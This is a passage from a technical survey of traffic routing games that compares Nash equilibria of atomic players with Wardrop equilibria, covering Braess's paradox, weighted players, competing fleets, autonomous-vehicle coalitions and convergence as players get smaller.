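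Suppose 30,000 people each make the trip on one day in ten, so that 3,000 travel on an average day. In the pure equilibrium, 13,330 of them always use route 1 when they drive. On average 1,333 of these drive on a given day, with a standard deviation of about 35, although nobody chooses a route at random. Real counts show similar variation. Cominetti and colleagues plot the traffic on one road segment in Dublin in three successive ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings over two years. The counts varied persistently from day to day, roughly as a Poisson distribution would predict, which is the usual pattern when many people each have a small chance of turning up. Variation in who travels and mixed strategies would both produce a spread of counts, so the data are at least as much evidence for the first as for the second.

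### Braess's paradox with two drivers and with many

Wardrop and Nash equilibria give nearly the same averages on two separate roads, but on a network where routes share links, a new road can do harm under one equilibrium and not the other.

In a 1968 paper in German, Dietrich Braess described how an extra road can make everybody's trip longer. Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) published the paper in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In the standard example, drivers travel from a suburb S to a city centre T through one of two junctions, A or B. The links from S to A and from B to T are narrow, and each takes x hours when a share x of all the traffic uses it. The links from A to T and from S to B are wide and always take one hour. At equilibrium, half the traffic takes each route, and every trip takes 1½ hours.

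Now the city builds a link from A to B with zero travel time. Drivers can take a zig-zag route, S–A–B–T, which uses both narrow links. A narrow link takes at most an hour, even with all the traffic on it, so the zig-zag is never slower than either outer route. If some traffic takes an outer route, it skips one of the narrow links, and the zig-zag is then faster than that outer route. The only Wardrop equilibrium therefore puts all the traffic on the zig-zag, where the trip takes 2 hours. The new link adds half an hour to everyone's trip, and no driver can avoid the delay by switching routes alone, since the outer routes now take 2 hours as well. Engineers call this layout the Wheatstone network, after an electrical circuit of the same shape.

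Sagnol and Borndörfer model this network with 100 individual drivers and replace the hour with 100 minutes. Each car adds one minute to the travel time on a narrow link. Before the new link opens, 50 drivers take each route and each needs 150 minutes. A driver who switched routes would need 151. After the link opens, the first driver to try the zig-zag needs only 50 + 51 = 101 minutes. Others follow, and the zig-zag slows down until all 100 drivers use it and each needs 200 minutes.

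Drivers stop having an incentive to switch just before all 100 are on the zig-zag. When 98 drivers take the zig-zag and one remains on each outer route, the two outer drivers need 199 minutes each. Either would also need 199 minutes on the zig-zag, so neither gains by moving. The other 98 need 198 minutes and have no reason to switch. This is a Nash equilibrium with an average time of 198.02 minutes, slightly less than the 200 minutes at the Wardrop equilibrium.

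With only two drivers the difference becomes large. In Example 3.1 of their paper, Cominetti and colleagues give each driver half of the traffic, so a narrow link takes half an hour with one car and an hour with two. Suppose one driver takes the narrow link from S to A and the wide link to T, while the other takes the wide link from S to B and the narrow link to T. Each trip takes ½ + 1 = 1½ hours. If the first driver switched to the zig-zag, the link from S to A would still take half an hour, but the link from B to T would carry both cars and take an hour. That trip would also take 1½ hours, so the first driver has no reason to switch, and neither does the other.

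A driver who applied Wardrop's test would use the current half-hour travel time on the link from B to T, expect the zig-zag to take one hour, and switch. The Wardrop and Nash tests disagree only because of the "+ 1" in c(k + 1), which adds half an hour when there are two drivers.

Both drivers taking the zig-zag is also a Nash equilibrium. Each needs 2 hours, and a driver who switched to either outer route would still need 2 hours. Travel time per driver can therefore be either 1½ or 2 hours in a Nash equilibrium, but only 2 hours in a Wardrop equilibrium. Rosenthal's sum R equals 3 in both Nash patterns. With two drivers, then, the new link may or may not do harm, and the theory gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

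Some of this survives with more drivers. If two or more drivers share an outer route, one of them can always gain by taking the zig-zag, because the narrow link that this driver now avoids would still have at least one car missing and would take less than an hour. At most one driver can therefore remain on each outer route in a pure equilibrium. Cominetti and colleagues list only the equilibria in which at least n − 1 of the n drivers take the zig-zag for certain, but the pattern with one driver on each outer route and n − 2 on the zig-zag passes the switching test for every n. Its average time is

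2 − 2/n + 2/n² hours.

That is 1.5 hours for two drivers, 1.56 for three, 1.82 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. Three drivers avoid the paradox almost entirely, but a hundred hardly avoid it at all.

Extra equilibria can also be worse than Wardrop's. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, gives an example with three towns, U, V and W, and four drivers. One driver travels from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. The links from U to the other towns and the two links between V and W take x hours with x cars, and the links back to U take no time. If everyone takes the direct link, each driver needs one hour, or four in total, and nobody gains by switching. If everyone detours through the third town, two drivers need three hours each and the other two need two hours each, or ten in total, and still no driver gains by switching alone. The driver from U to V would meet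 two other cars on the direct link and still need three hours. If the same traffic were divisible, only the four-hour pattern would be an equilibrium.

The detour pattern also shows that an equilibrium need not minimize Rosenthal's sum R, although minimizing R always finds an equilibrium. R is 8 when everyone makes a detour and 4 when everyone drives direct.

### Players of different sizes

Players may also differ in size, as cars and lorries do. A player of size w who joins a road with flow x raises its flow to x + w, so the switching test compares the player's current travel time with c(x + w).

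A few large players among many small ones may not change how many vehicles use each route at equilibrium. Suppose the 3,000 vehicles consist of 2,000 single cars and ten convoys of 100. Whichever routes the convoys take, the cars can arrange themselves so that 1,333 vehicles are on route 1. The cars then have no reason to switch routes, and a convoy has even less reason to, because it would slow its new route more than a single car would.

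In general, though, Rosenthal's proof fails when players differ in size. R adds up the travel times that vehicles would have if they joined a link one after another, and the order doesn't matter when all cars are equal. For unequal players, the natural fix is to multiply each player's time on joining by the player's size. Suppose a link has travel time x and two players of sizes 1 and 2. If the small one joins first, the sum is 1×1 + 2×3 = 7, and if the large one joins first, it is 2×2 + 1×3 = 7. But on a link with travel time x², the two orders give 1×1 + 2×9 = 19 and 2×4 + 1×9 = 17, so the traffic pattern alone no longer determines the sum.

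The order does not matter when the travel time is affine, meaning a straight line ax + b, so we can always treat the player about to switch as the last to have joined. A switch then changes the repaired sum by the player's size times the change in its travel time, and the existence proof works as before. Games with affine travel times therefore always have a pure equilibrium, whatever the players' sizes. Sagnol and Borndörfer write the sum without referring to an order. For each link, they add x·c(x) to the total of w·c(w) over the players on it, where w is a player's size. Their sum is twice the one above.

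With curved cost functions, a pure equilibrium may not exist. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of games without one, the smallest of which has two players. In road terms, every trip crosses a river by a north or south bridge, then a hill by a north or south tunnel. With x hundred vehicles, a bridge takes 10x minutes and a tunnel takes 4.5x² minutes. A convoy of 100 vehicles must use either both northern links or both southern ones, while a convoy of 50 must change sides between the river and the hill.

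Whatever they choose, the two convoys meet on exactly one link, and either of them can change that meeting place from a bridge to a tunnel or back by switching routes. Their travel times are:

| Where the convoys meet | Convoy of 100 | Convoy of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| On a bridge | 19.5 minutes | 16.1 minutes |
| In a tunnel | 20.1 minutes | 15.1 minutes |

The large convoy prefers to meet on a bridge and the small one in a tunnel, so one of them always wants to switch. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with each convoy tossing a coin to choose its route. If traffic were divisible, a Wardrop equilibrium would exist because the cost functions are continuous.

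This example restricts which routes each convoy may use, but an equilibrium can fail to exist even without such restrictions. Roughgarden gives an example in which two players, of sizes 1 and 2, have the same origin and destination and may use any route. The network is Braess's with a direct road added and with different travel times, some of them quadratic. One player always gains by switching routes, and the switches repeat in a cycle of four.

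Harks and Klimm determined which families of continuous cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium in games with three or more players, on every network and for every combination of player sizes. Either every function in the family must be affine, or every function must have the form a·e^(φx) + b with the same φ. The fourth-power formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads fits neither condition, and they conclude that with costs of this type, a game with only three players can lack a pure equilibrium.

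That result concerns the worst network, and some networks always have a pure equilibrium as long as costs never fall as traffic rises. Parallel roads are among them, so the two-route example has a pure equilibrium however unequal the players are. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024) cites a more general theorem by Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking. It covers every game in which each player's strategies form a matroid, which means roughly that a player can get from any strategy to any other by exchanging one link at a time, using only allowed strategies along the way. Choosing one of several parallel roads is the simplest case. Routes through a network usually fail this condition, because replacing one link of a route tends to leave a gap.

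Where no pure equilibrium exists, a forecaster could settle for a pattern in which no player can gain much by switching routes. Christodoulou and colleagues measure this gain as the ratio of a player's present time to its time after switching. If every cost function is a polynomial of degree d with no negative coefficients, there is always a pattern in which no player can improve by a factor of more than d. For the fourth-power road formula, this guarantees only that no player can cut its travel time by more than three quarters. In the worst known example of that degree without a pure equilibrium, some player can always improve, but only by a factor of about 1.15, which cuts its travel time by about 13%.

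## Nash equilibrium when fleets control part of the traffic

### The fleet's rule

A delivery company wants the lowest combined travel time for its vans, even if some have to take a slower road. It therefore counts the delay each van causes the others.

Let f be the company's own flow on a road and x the whole flow, including everyone else's. The company's vehicles spend f·c(x) minutes there altogether. If the company adds a vehicle while everyone else stays put, this total rises by about

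c(x) + f·c′(x).

The fleet's marginal cost on that road is the sum from the system optimum with f in place of x, because the company counts only the delay to its own vehicles.

If the marginal costs of two roads differ, the company can save time by moving a few vehicles from the road with the higher marginal cost to the other. At a Nash equilibrium, each fleet's marginal cost is therefore equal on all the roads it uses, and at least as high on any road it doesn't use. When routes share links, the marginal cost of a route is the sum of the marginal costs of its links.

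Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, write this condition as a variational inequality, like the one for Wardrop's equilibrium but with marginal costs in place of travel times. They assume that travel times rise with flow at a steady or increasing rate. Each company's problem is then convex, as Beckmann's is, so any flow that satisfies the condition is an equilibrium. A pure equilibrium, in which nobody chooses at random, always exists. This is true even with the fourth-power road formula, under which convoys that must stay together may have no pure equilibrium.

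The rule for competing fleets falls between two extremes. A player whose own flow is close to zero compares only travel times, as Wardrop's drivers do. A single company that controls all the traffic has f = x, so its rule becomes the condition for the system optimum.

### Two fleets on two routes

Suppose two companies each control 1,500 of the 3,000 vehicles in the running example. They face the same problem, so each has half of the flow on each route, and the rule gives

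10 + x₁/100 + x₁/200 = 15 + x₂/200 + x₂/400.

In the solution, about 1,222 vehicles take route 1 and 1,778 take route 2. Each company sends 611 vehicles by route 1 and 889 by route 2.

| | Vehicles on route 1 | Time on route 1 | Time on route 2 | Total vehicle-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrop equilibrium | 1,333 | 23.3 minutes | 23.3 minutes | 70,000 |
| Two equal fleets | 1,222 | 22.2 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 69,630 |
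| System optimum | 1,167 | 21.7 minutes | 24.2 minutes | 69,583 |

Route 2 now takes 100 seconds longer than route 1, but neither company would gain by moving any of its vehicles to route 1. If a company switched one van, that van would save 1.67 minutes, and the company's 889 vans on route 2 would save a total of 4.44 minutes. But its 611 vans on route 1 would lose a total of 6.11 minutes, which cancels the gain. An engineer who measured these travel times and expected them to be equal, as in Wardrop's equilibrium, might wrongly conclude that traffic had not settled yet.

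The fleets save 370 of the 417 vehicle-minutes that perfect coordination could save, or 89%. Even perfect coordination would save little time per trip, though. The fleets shorten the average trip by about seven seconds, so they change the gap between the routes' travel times much more than they change the average.

Some of a company's drivers have to take the slower route, but the company can rotate them. Cominetti and colleagues make a similar point about route guidance services, whose users would gain on average if the service assigned them to routes at random.

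The traffic divides the same way when the companies differ in size, as long as both use both routes. In this example, a fleet of F vehicles facing these travel times puts (F + 333)/3 of them on route 1. Fleets of 2,000 and 1,000 would therefore put 778 and 444 vehicles there, again 1,222 in total. The total stays the same because the two companies' flows on each road add up to x, so adding their conditions gives an equation that doesn't depend on the individual fleet sizes. The smaller company has a slightly lower average travel time, 23.15 minutes compared with 23.24, because it sends a larger share of its vehicles on the faster route. If it had fewer than 167 vehicles, it would send all of them that way.

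### How fleets can make traffic worse

Traffic with a few large players does not always do better than traffic with many small ones, even though large players take more of the congestion into account. Cominetti and colleagues give a small counterexample.

Company A has two units of traffic and can use link 1 or link 2. Company B has three units, travels between a different pair of places, and can use link 2 or link 3. Links 1 and 2 take x minutes at flow x, and link 3 takes 2x. If every driver chose their own route, all of A's traffic would take link 1, while B's would put two units on link 2 and one on link 3. Every trip would last two minutes, and the total travel time would be 10.

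Each company now chooses routes for its own vehicles. Company A has two units on link 1, so its marginal cost there is 2 + 2 = 4. It has no traffic on link 2, so its marginal cost there is just the travel time of 2. A therefore moves vehicles onto link 2, where the delay they cause falls on B. B responds by moving a little traffic from link 2 to link 3, but less than A added. At the Nash equilibrium, A has 0.52 units on link 2 and B has 1.91. A's total travel time falls from 4 to 3.46 while B's rises from 6 to 7.02, so their combined total rises by almost 5%, from 10 to about 10.48.

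In the two-route example, each company had vehicles on both routes and so counted part of the delay wherever it sent a van. Here, A starts with no vehicles on link 2 and can shift congestion from its own vehicles to B's. Coordination also can't improve on the Wardrop equilibrium in this case, because it is already the system optimum. Dafermos and Sparrow showed in 1969 that the two coincide when every link's time is a constant multiple of its flow. Any departure from this equilibrium increases total travel time, and a more elaborate example of this kind raises the loss to at least 17%.

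The example builds on a paradox that Catoni and Pallottino published in 1991. *Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes* uses numerical examples to show that total cost need not fall when the number of uncooperative players does. Catoni and Pallottino were concerned with route guidance systems, which planners hoped would relieve congestion by rerouting vehicles. Cominetti and colleagues add that companies that merge can do worse than they did as competitors, and that their rivals may benefit.

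The three-link example contradicts a theorem that Krylatov and Zakharov state in *Game-Theoretic Approach for Modeling of Selfish and Group Routing*. They model competing navigation providers as large players. According to the theorem, total time under competition always lies between the system optimum and the Wardrop equilibrium. They conclude that cities would have shorter average trips with fewer providers. Their model assumes every provider has some users on every trip, whereas A and B serve one trip each, but adding a few vehicles for each company on the trips it doesn't serve would hardly change the numbers.

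### When fleets cannot do worse

The theorem does hold for identical fleets that all travel between the same two places, and the proof is short. Suppose there are K of them. If we add up their marginal costs on a link, the own flows sum to x, and the result is

K·c(x) + x·c′(x).

This is the slope of x·c(x), the total time on the link, plus K − 1 times the slope of the area under c(x). The equilibrium flow therefore minimizes T + (K − 1)B, where T is total travel time and B is the quantity minimized in Beckmann's problem. The Wardrop flow minimizes B alone, so the fleets' flow cannot have a lower B. If the fleets' flow had a higher T, the Wardrop flow would have a lower T + (K − 1)B, which is impossible. The fleets' total travel time is therefore never higher than that of the Wardrop flow, on any network.

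Real fleets are rarely identical. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, allow fleets of any size but require all traffic to have the same origin and destination and the network to be series-parallel, meaning it can be built by repeatedly joining smaller pieces end to end or side by side. This includes two parallel roads but excludes Braess's network with its connecting link. On series-parallel networks, total travel time with fleets is never higher than it would be if all drivers chose their routes individually. When travel time is a straight-line function of traffic, the proof starts with equal fleets and gradually moves traffic from smaller fleets to larger ones, showing that the total never rises. A further argument extends the result to curved functions.

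Neither theorem applies to the three-link example, because its companies serve different trips. This is also normal for fleets in a city, so the theorems do not rule out harm from them.

### More than one equilibrium

The two-fleet solution above is the only equilibrium of that game. Suppose there were a different equilibrium with at least as much total traffic on route 1. Some company would then have more of its own vehicles on route 1 than in the first equilibrium. Its marginal cost would be higher on route 1, where its own flow is higher and the total is no lower, and lower on route 2, where its own flow is lower and the total is no higher. The company was willing to use route 2 in the first equilibrium, so in the second it would gain by moving vehicles back there, which means the second is not an equilibrium.

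On a larger network this argument can fail. A company may increase its own flow on a link while the total flow there falls, and its marginal cost could then rise or fall. In 2009, *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, by Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, gave the first examples in which this produces two equilibria even though all companies experience the same delay on the same road. A forecaster can therefore know every fleet's size and every link's cost function and still have two predictions. By contrast, all Wardrop equilibria have the same travel times under the usual assumptions.

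Bhaskar and colleagues also determined which network shapes have only one equilibrium for every reasonable choice of travel times. They suppose that a network has two equilibria and look for a loop of links around which some company's traffic shifts in the same direction as the total from one equilibrium to the other. Such a loop leads to the same contradiction as on two routes, so a network where one can always be found has a single equilibrium.

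With two companies, whatever their origins and destinations, the guarantee holds unless the network contains a layout in which each of four junctions connects directly to the other three. This includes layouts that appear only after removing some links and shrinking others to a point. Braess's network has only five of the six connections, so the guarantee holds there. If there are more companies but they all make the same trip and come in only two sizes, a series-parallel network is enough. With three or more types of company, the guarantee holds only in networks that are close to a set of parallel roads.

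Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, had already shown that "nearly parallel" networks are the ones that guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium for fleets with one origin and one destination. These networks are a few simple layouts, alone or joined in series. Milchtaich had found that the same networks guarantee unique equilibrium costs for individual drivers whom congestion affects differently. The match makes some sense because fleets of different sizes also respond differently to the same congestion, even if their vehicles are identical.

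Few cities have road networks made up only of parallel roads, but the form of the travel-time functions can also guarantee a unique equilibrium. If travel time on each road is a linear function of traffic, the equilibrium is unique on any network because it minimizes a convex function given by Cominetti and colleagues. Altman and others proved uniqueness for polynomials up to the third degree. Their result does not cover the US Bureau of Public Roads formula, which has a fourth power.

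In November 2026, Harks proved in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* that the equilibrium is unique for a broader class of games. In these games, companies divide their vehicles among parallel roads, but each may be limited in how many it can send along certain groups of roads, for example because only some of its lorries fit under low bridges. The limits must show diminishing returns, meaning that adding a road to a group never raises the limit by more than adding it to a smaller group within that group would. The cost of a given flow may differ between companies. Harks also gave a method for computing the equilibrium exactly if costs are straight-line functions of flow.

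All these results treat vehicles as divisible. In *Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior*, Altman and Touati (2015) studied players who each route a whole number of indivisible units over a network with three links. They found several equilibria even when link costs were strictly convex, and some were lopsided although the network was symmetric.

### Fleets among individual drivers

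Most roads carry fleets and private cars together. In 1988 Patrick Harker introduced the "mixed behavior equilibrium" for such traffic. Each fleet equalizes its marginal costs, each individual driver takes a quickest route, and both respond to the same travel times.

A fleet in this sense need not own its vehicles. Cominetti and colleagues suggest that route guidance providers could act as large players, and Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, count drivers who follow a service such as Google Maps as a possible coordinated group. But a service behaves like a fleet only if it tries to minimize its users' combined travel time. If it just shows each user the currently quickest route, its users behave like Wardrop's drivers, no matter how many there are.

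Suppose one company controls 1,500 vehicles in the running example and individual drivers control the other 1,500. As long as individual drivers use both routes, they keep the two travel times equal. The company's marginal costs on the two routes are then equal only if f₁/100 = f₂/200, so it sends 500 vehicles by route 1 and 1,000 by route 2. Of the individual drivers, 833 take route 1 and 667 take route 2. The total on each route is the same as at the Wardrop equilibrium, and every trip takes 23⅓ minutes.

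The company has changed nothing, because whenever it takes a vehicle off route 1 to relieve congestion, an individual driver moves in from route 2. This holds until the company controls 2,500 of the 3,000 vehicles, when no individual drivers are left on route 2. A larger fleet does change travel times, but individual drivers get most of the benefit. With 2,700 vehicles in the fleet, route 1 takes 22.67 minutes and route 2 takes 23.67. The 300 individual drivers all use route 1 and save 40 seconds each, while the company's vehicles save about one and a half seconds on average.

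The effect of a fleet depends on who else is on the road. Two companies with 1,500 vehicles each achieved most of the possible saving, but one such company among individual drivers achieved none of it.

On other networks the company can even hurt itself, as another example from Cominetti and colleagues shows. One unit of individual traffic and one unit of fleet traffic make different trips but can share a road that takes x minutes when x units of traffic use it. The individual drivers' alternative takes 1.9 minutes and the fleet's takes 2.8. If the fleet's drivers chose for themselves, all of them would use the shared road, and individual drivers would join them until it took 1.9 minutes, so the fleet's total travel time would be 1.9.

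When a company controls the fleet, it sends a tenth of its traffic by the 2.8-minute road to speed up the rest. Individual drivers fill the space this frees, so the shared road still takes 1.9 minutes. The fleet's total travel time rises to 1.99, while the individual drivers' total stays the same. The company cannot lower its total by bringing that tenth back, because all the individual traffic is now on the shared road. Adding the whole fleet would make the road take 2 minutes and raise the fleet's total to 2. The company would do better if it could commit to keeping the whole fleet on the shared road, but a Nash equilibrium requires a best reply to what the other drivers are doing now.

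Jamróz and Kucharski assume that human drivers choose first each day and that the fleet's controller then assigns its vehicles, knowing what the humans will do. They consider this a reasonable approximation where people take many days to react. In the running example, suppose that a company takes control of half the vehicles on each route at the Wardrop equilibrium, and that the other drivers stay where they are. The company moves 83 vehicles to route 2, which shortens its average trip by about four seconds. Trips become 50 seconds shorter for individual drivers on route 1 and 25 seconds longer for those on route 2. Once the drivers on route 2 notice and start to switch, the company's advantage disappears. A company might therefore benefit from people's slowness to react even when it would gain nothing at equilibrium.

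Jamróz and Kucharski also ask whether a city could detect what a fleet is doing. They assume that the city knows the fleet's size and objective but can count only the total traffic on each route. If the fleet gives more weight to its own travel time than to other people's, these totals are enough to work out the fleet's flow on each route. After the company's move in the example, the city would count 1,250 vehicles on route 1 and 1,750 on route 2. With 1,500 vehicles in the fleet, the marginal-cost rule holds only if 583 of them are on route 1. If the fleet instead minimized everyone's total time, the method would fail, because the fleet's objective would depend only on the total on each route, and many divisions of its vehicles lead to the same total.

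The models so far assume that everyone knows the travel times. In *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026) let travel times depend on something uncertain, such as an accident or the weather, about which the company and individual drivers receive different information. The company minimizes its expected total time, and each driver picks the route with the lowest expected time given the information they received. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if travel times are convex.

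In its worked example, the company and the individual drivers each have one unit of traffic. The travel time in minutes on link 1 is four times its flow, plus one extra minute with probability ¾. On link 2 it is eight times the flow. The company receives no useful information, while each individual driver receives one of two messages, the first of which indicates a higher chance of the extra minute. At equilibrium, link 1 is used by two thirds of the company's vehicles, 5/12 of the drivers with the first message and 11/12 of those with the second. Both links then take 5⅓ minutes when there is no extra delay and 6 minutes when there is. Here too, individual drivers bring about the Wardrop flow despite the fleet, although none of them knows for certain whether there is an extra delay.

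The equilibrium is unique if travel times strictly rise with flow and 2c′(x) is greater than f·c″(x) at every possible flow, where c(x) is a link's travel time at total flow x and f is the fleet's flow on that link. Travel times that rise linearly always meet this condition. With the fourth-power road formula, the condition holds only while the fleet makes up less than two thirds of a link's traffic. If the fleet's share could reach two thirds on some link, the condition doesn't guarantee uniqueness, though there may still be only one equilibrium.

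### Coalitions of autonomous vehicles

A fleet owner can send some vehicles on a slower trip for the benefit of the rest. Independent drivers who can communicate might also agree to change routes as a group, but each would presumably join only if their own trip became faster. Such an agreement is possible even at a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by changing routes alone. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change routes together in a way that benefits every member.

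Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, looked for such groups in a traffic simulation. Ten autonomous cars shared the road with either five or thirteen human drivers, and each car could take a short route or a longer one. At the starting equilibrium, all cars took the short route, which also minimized total travel time.

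The two routes met at traffic lights that responded to demand. In the main scenario, if at least two cars used the longer route, its green phase grew from 19 to 31 seconds, and the short route's shrank from 21 to 9. A car that switched alone would not trigger the change and would lose time. The researchers simulated all 1,024 combinations of choices by the ten autonomous cars and searched for groups that could gain together.

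With 15 vehicles in total, three autonomous cars could cut their trips from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57 by switching routes together, but this lengthened other cars' trips. One autonomous car still on the short route went from 27 to 77 seconds, and the average for all ten autonomous cars rose from 48.3 to 56.6 seconds.

The car left with a 77-second trip would then follow the group and cut its time to 53 seconds, and later a human driver would switch as well. After that, no autonomous car could gain by changing routes alone. The three original members were still slightly faster than at the start, with trips of 57, 52 and 56 seconds, but the average for the ten autonomous cars had risen to 59.9 seconds. Each car that switched did so to save time, but traffic had moved from a good equilibrium to a worse one.

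Across different signal timings, thresholds and numbers of human drivers, the researchers found 244 settings in which a coalition could form, all of which relied on the responsive signals. They proved that with fixed signals, no group could gain by leaving this equilibrium. The last member of the group to drive down the longer route would have been at least as fast without the others ahead. If it gains with the group, it would therefore also have gained by switching alone, and the starting pattern would not have been an equilibrium. The case with responsive signals resembles the give-way junction, where a small group could also gain by switching.

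The scenario also requires a lot of foresight. The car that organizes the group has to know everyone's travel time under every combination of choices, and the signals adjust overnight, so the members must switch a day before they benefit. Psarou and colleagues suggest that a large operator could work out the travel times with nightly simulations, but checking every combination is impossible with more than a few cars. They present the study as a proof that such coalitions can exist and leave open how often they would form on real roads.

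## How fast the difference shrinks as players get smaller

### One car and one fleet

The US Bureau of Public Roads formula gives an idea of how much a player delays its own traffic. It multiplies the empty-road travel time by 1 + 0.15(x/Q)⁴ on a road with traffic flow x and capacity Q. Traffic models commonly use costs of this form, a constant plus a multiple of x⁴, according to *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021).

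Under the formula, a road that takes ten minutes when empty takes 11.5 minutes at its full capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour. The slope at that point is 10 × 0.6/2,000, or 0.003 minutes per vehicle, so one more vehicle an hour adds 0.18 seconds to the trip. A fleet with 20% of the flow has 400 vehicles an hour on the road, so the own-delay term f·c′(x) in its marginal cost is 400 × 0.003 = 1.2 minutes.

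For this formula, the own-delay term is four times the fleet's share of the flow, multiplied by the delay that congestion adds to the empty-road time. On a road that carries more traffic at the same degree of congestion, a single car's effect is smaller, but a 20% fleet's effect is the same. Both effects grow with congestion. At half of capacity, one more vehicle adds about 0.02 seconds to each trip, and the 20% fleet's own-delay term is 4.5 seconds. At twice capacity, where the trip takes 34 minutes, one more vehicle adds 1.4 seconds and the fleet's term is 19 minutes.

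These figures describe what a player takes into account when choosing routes, but they don't measure how far the traffic moves as a result. If K equal fleets share the 3,000 vehicles in the running example and each equalizes its marginal costs across the routes, route 1 carries 1,000 + 333⅓ × K/(K + 1) vehicles, compared with 1,333⅓ at the Wardrop equilibrium.

| Equal fleets | Vehicles in each | Vehicles on route 1 | Extra time on route 2 |
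|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,222.2 | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 300 | 1,303.0 | 27 seconds |
| 100 | 30 | 1,330.0 | 3 seconds |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1,333.2 | 0.1 seconds |

With K fleets, the flow on route 1 is 333⅓/(K + 1) vehicles below the Wardrop flow, so having ten times as many fleets reduces the gap to roughly a tenth. Larger networks have no such simple formula, and mathematicians took several decades to establish under what conditions the gap disappears there too.

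### From replicas to arbitrary small players

Haurie and Marcotte gave the first proof that Nash equilibria approach a Wardrop equilibrium as players get smaller, in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*, a 1983 report published as a journal article in 1985. Their players can split traffic among routes, and the amount of traffic on each trip depends on its travel cost. They replaced each player with n identical players, each controlling 1/n of the original traffic. As n grows, each player's own-delay term shrinks, so the total link flows approach a Wardrop equilibrium.

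When each player must choose a single option, a finite game can have many very different equilibria. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) studies players of equal size who each pick one action, such as one of several parallel roads, and who may differ in how much crowding bothers them. If there are as many players as roads and crowding is bad enough, every arrangement with one player per road is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by moving alone, even if some would like to trade places.

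Suppose two drivers live near different roads. Each needs 10 + 10x minutes on the nearer road and 12 + 10x on the farther one, where x is the number of drivers on that road. If both take the farther road, each needs 22 minutes. This arrangement is stable because a driver who moved alone to the nearer road would join the other driver there and need 30 minutes, even though each would need only 20 if they swapped roads.

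Suppose each driver is replaced by m copies, each 1/m of the original size. If all the copies are on their farther road, a copy that switches to the nearer one needs 20 + 10/m minutes. With six or more copies per driver, this is less than the 22 minutes on the farther road, so the bad arrangement is no longer an equilibrium. The only one left has everybody on the nearer road. Milchtaich proved that in almost all such games, the set of equilibria shrinks as m grows to a single point, the equilibrium of the game with infinitely small players. "Almost all" excludes coincidences in which the limiting game itself has several equilibria.

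Both results rely on copying a fixed cast of players, although Milchtaich also covered sequences of games in which only the mix of player types settles down. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, started from the other end. They took a continuum of players who may all differ, for instance in how much traffic they can put on each link, and grouped similar ones into a finite number of larger players who can split their traffic. If the grouping reproduces the players' options exactly, the squared distance between the Nash and Wardrop link flows is at most a constant times

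(size of the largest player) × (steepest slope of any cost function) / (gentlest slope).

If the grouping is only approximate, the bound has a second term for the mismatch. The result covers only parallel links, but it gives a rate of convergence. Since the bound applies to the square of the distance, players must be a quarter of the size to halve the guaranteed limit on the distance. In the running example, halving the players' size nearly halves the actual distance, so convergence can be faster than the bound guarantees.

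### Players who keep to one route

Cominetti and colleagues proved the corresponding result for atomic unsplittable games in their paper on large congestion games. It holds for any network, for players of different sizes with different origins and destinations, and for every equilibrium, pure or mixed. If the total traffic between each origin and destination approaches a fixed amount while the size of the largest player approaches zero, the link flows approach those of a Wardrop equilibrium. If there are several Wardrop equilibria, the flows may keep moving from near one to near another. Total travel time and the price of anarchy also converge.

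The first of the proof's two steps shows that the randomness in link flows disappears as players get smaller. If a player of size wᵢ takes a link with probability p, it contributes wᵢ²p(1 − p) to the variance of the link's flow, and this is at most wᵢ²/4. Players choose independently, so their contributions add. The sum of all the wᵢ² is at most w·d, where w is the size of the largest player and d is the total traffic. The variance of the flow on any link is therefore at most w·d/4, which approaches zero as w does.

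For 3,000 single cars, this bound gives a variance of at most 750 and a standard deviation of at most 27.4 vehicles, just above the 27 in the running example's most random equilibrium. For 30 convoys of 100 vehicles, the standard deviation is at most 274 vehicles. In a larger city, the standard deviation would be a larger number of cars but a smaller share of the traffic, and convergence here refers to the share.

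The second step shows that each player's own effect disappears. A Nash player compares its expected travel time on its own route with that on another, counting its own traffic on both. That traffic changes the flow on a link by at most w. If travel times are continuous, they change only slightly when w is small, and the random flows are already close to their averages. In the limit, the player compares the two routes' travel times at the same flow, which is Wardrop's condition.

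This step requires continuity because a toll that starts above a threshold flow can make the cost jump when one car is added, however small that car is compared with the total flow.

### How good the guarantee is

The theorem on its own does not tell a forecaster whether 3,000 drivers are enough. For that, Cominetti and colleagues give an error bound. On every link, the root-mean-square difference between the Nash flow and the Wardrop flow is at most θ√w, where

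θ = √(d/4) + √(κd(2c′max + Ld/4)/c′min).

Here κ is the largest number of links in any route, c′max and c′min are the steepest and gentlest slopes of the cost functions, and L is an upper bound on how quickly those slopes change. The first term comes from the randomness of the flows. The second comes from each player's own effect on travel times and from the curvature of the cost functions, which makes the average travel time differ from the travel time at the average flow.

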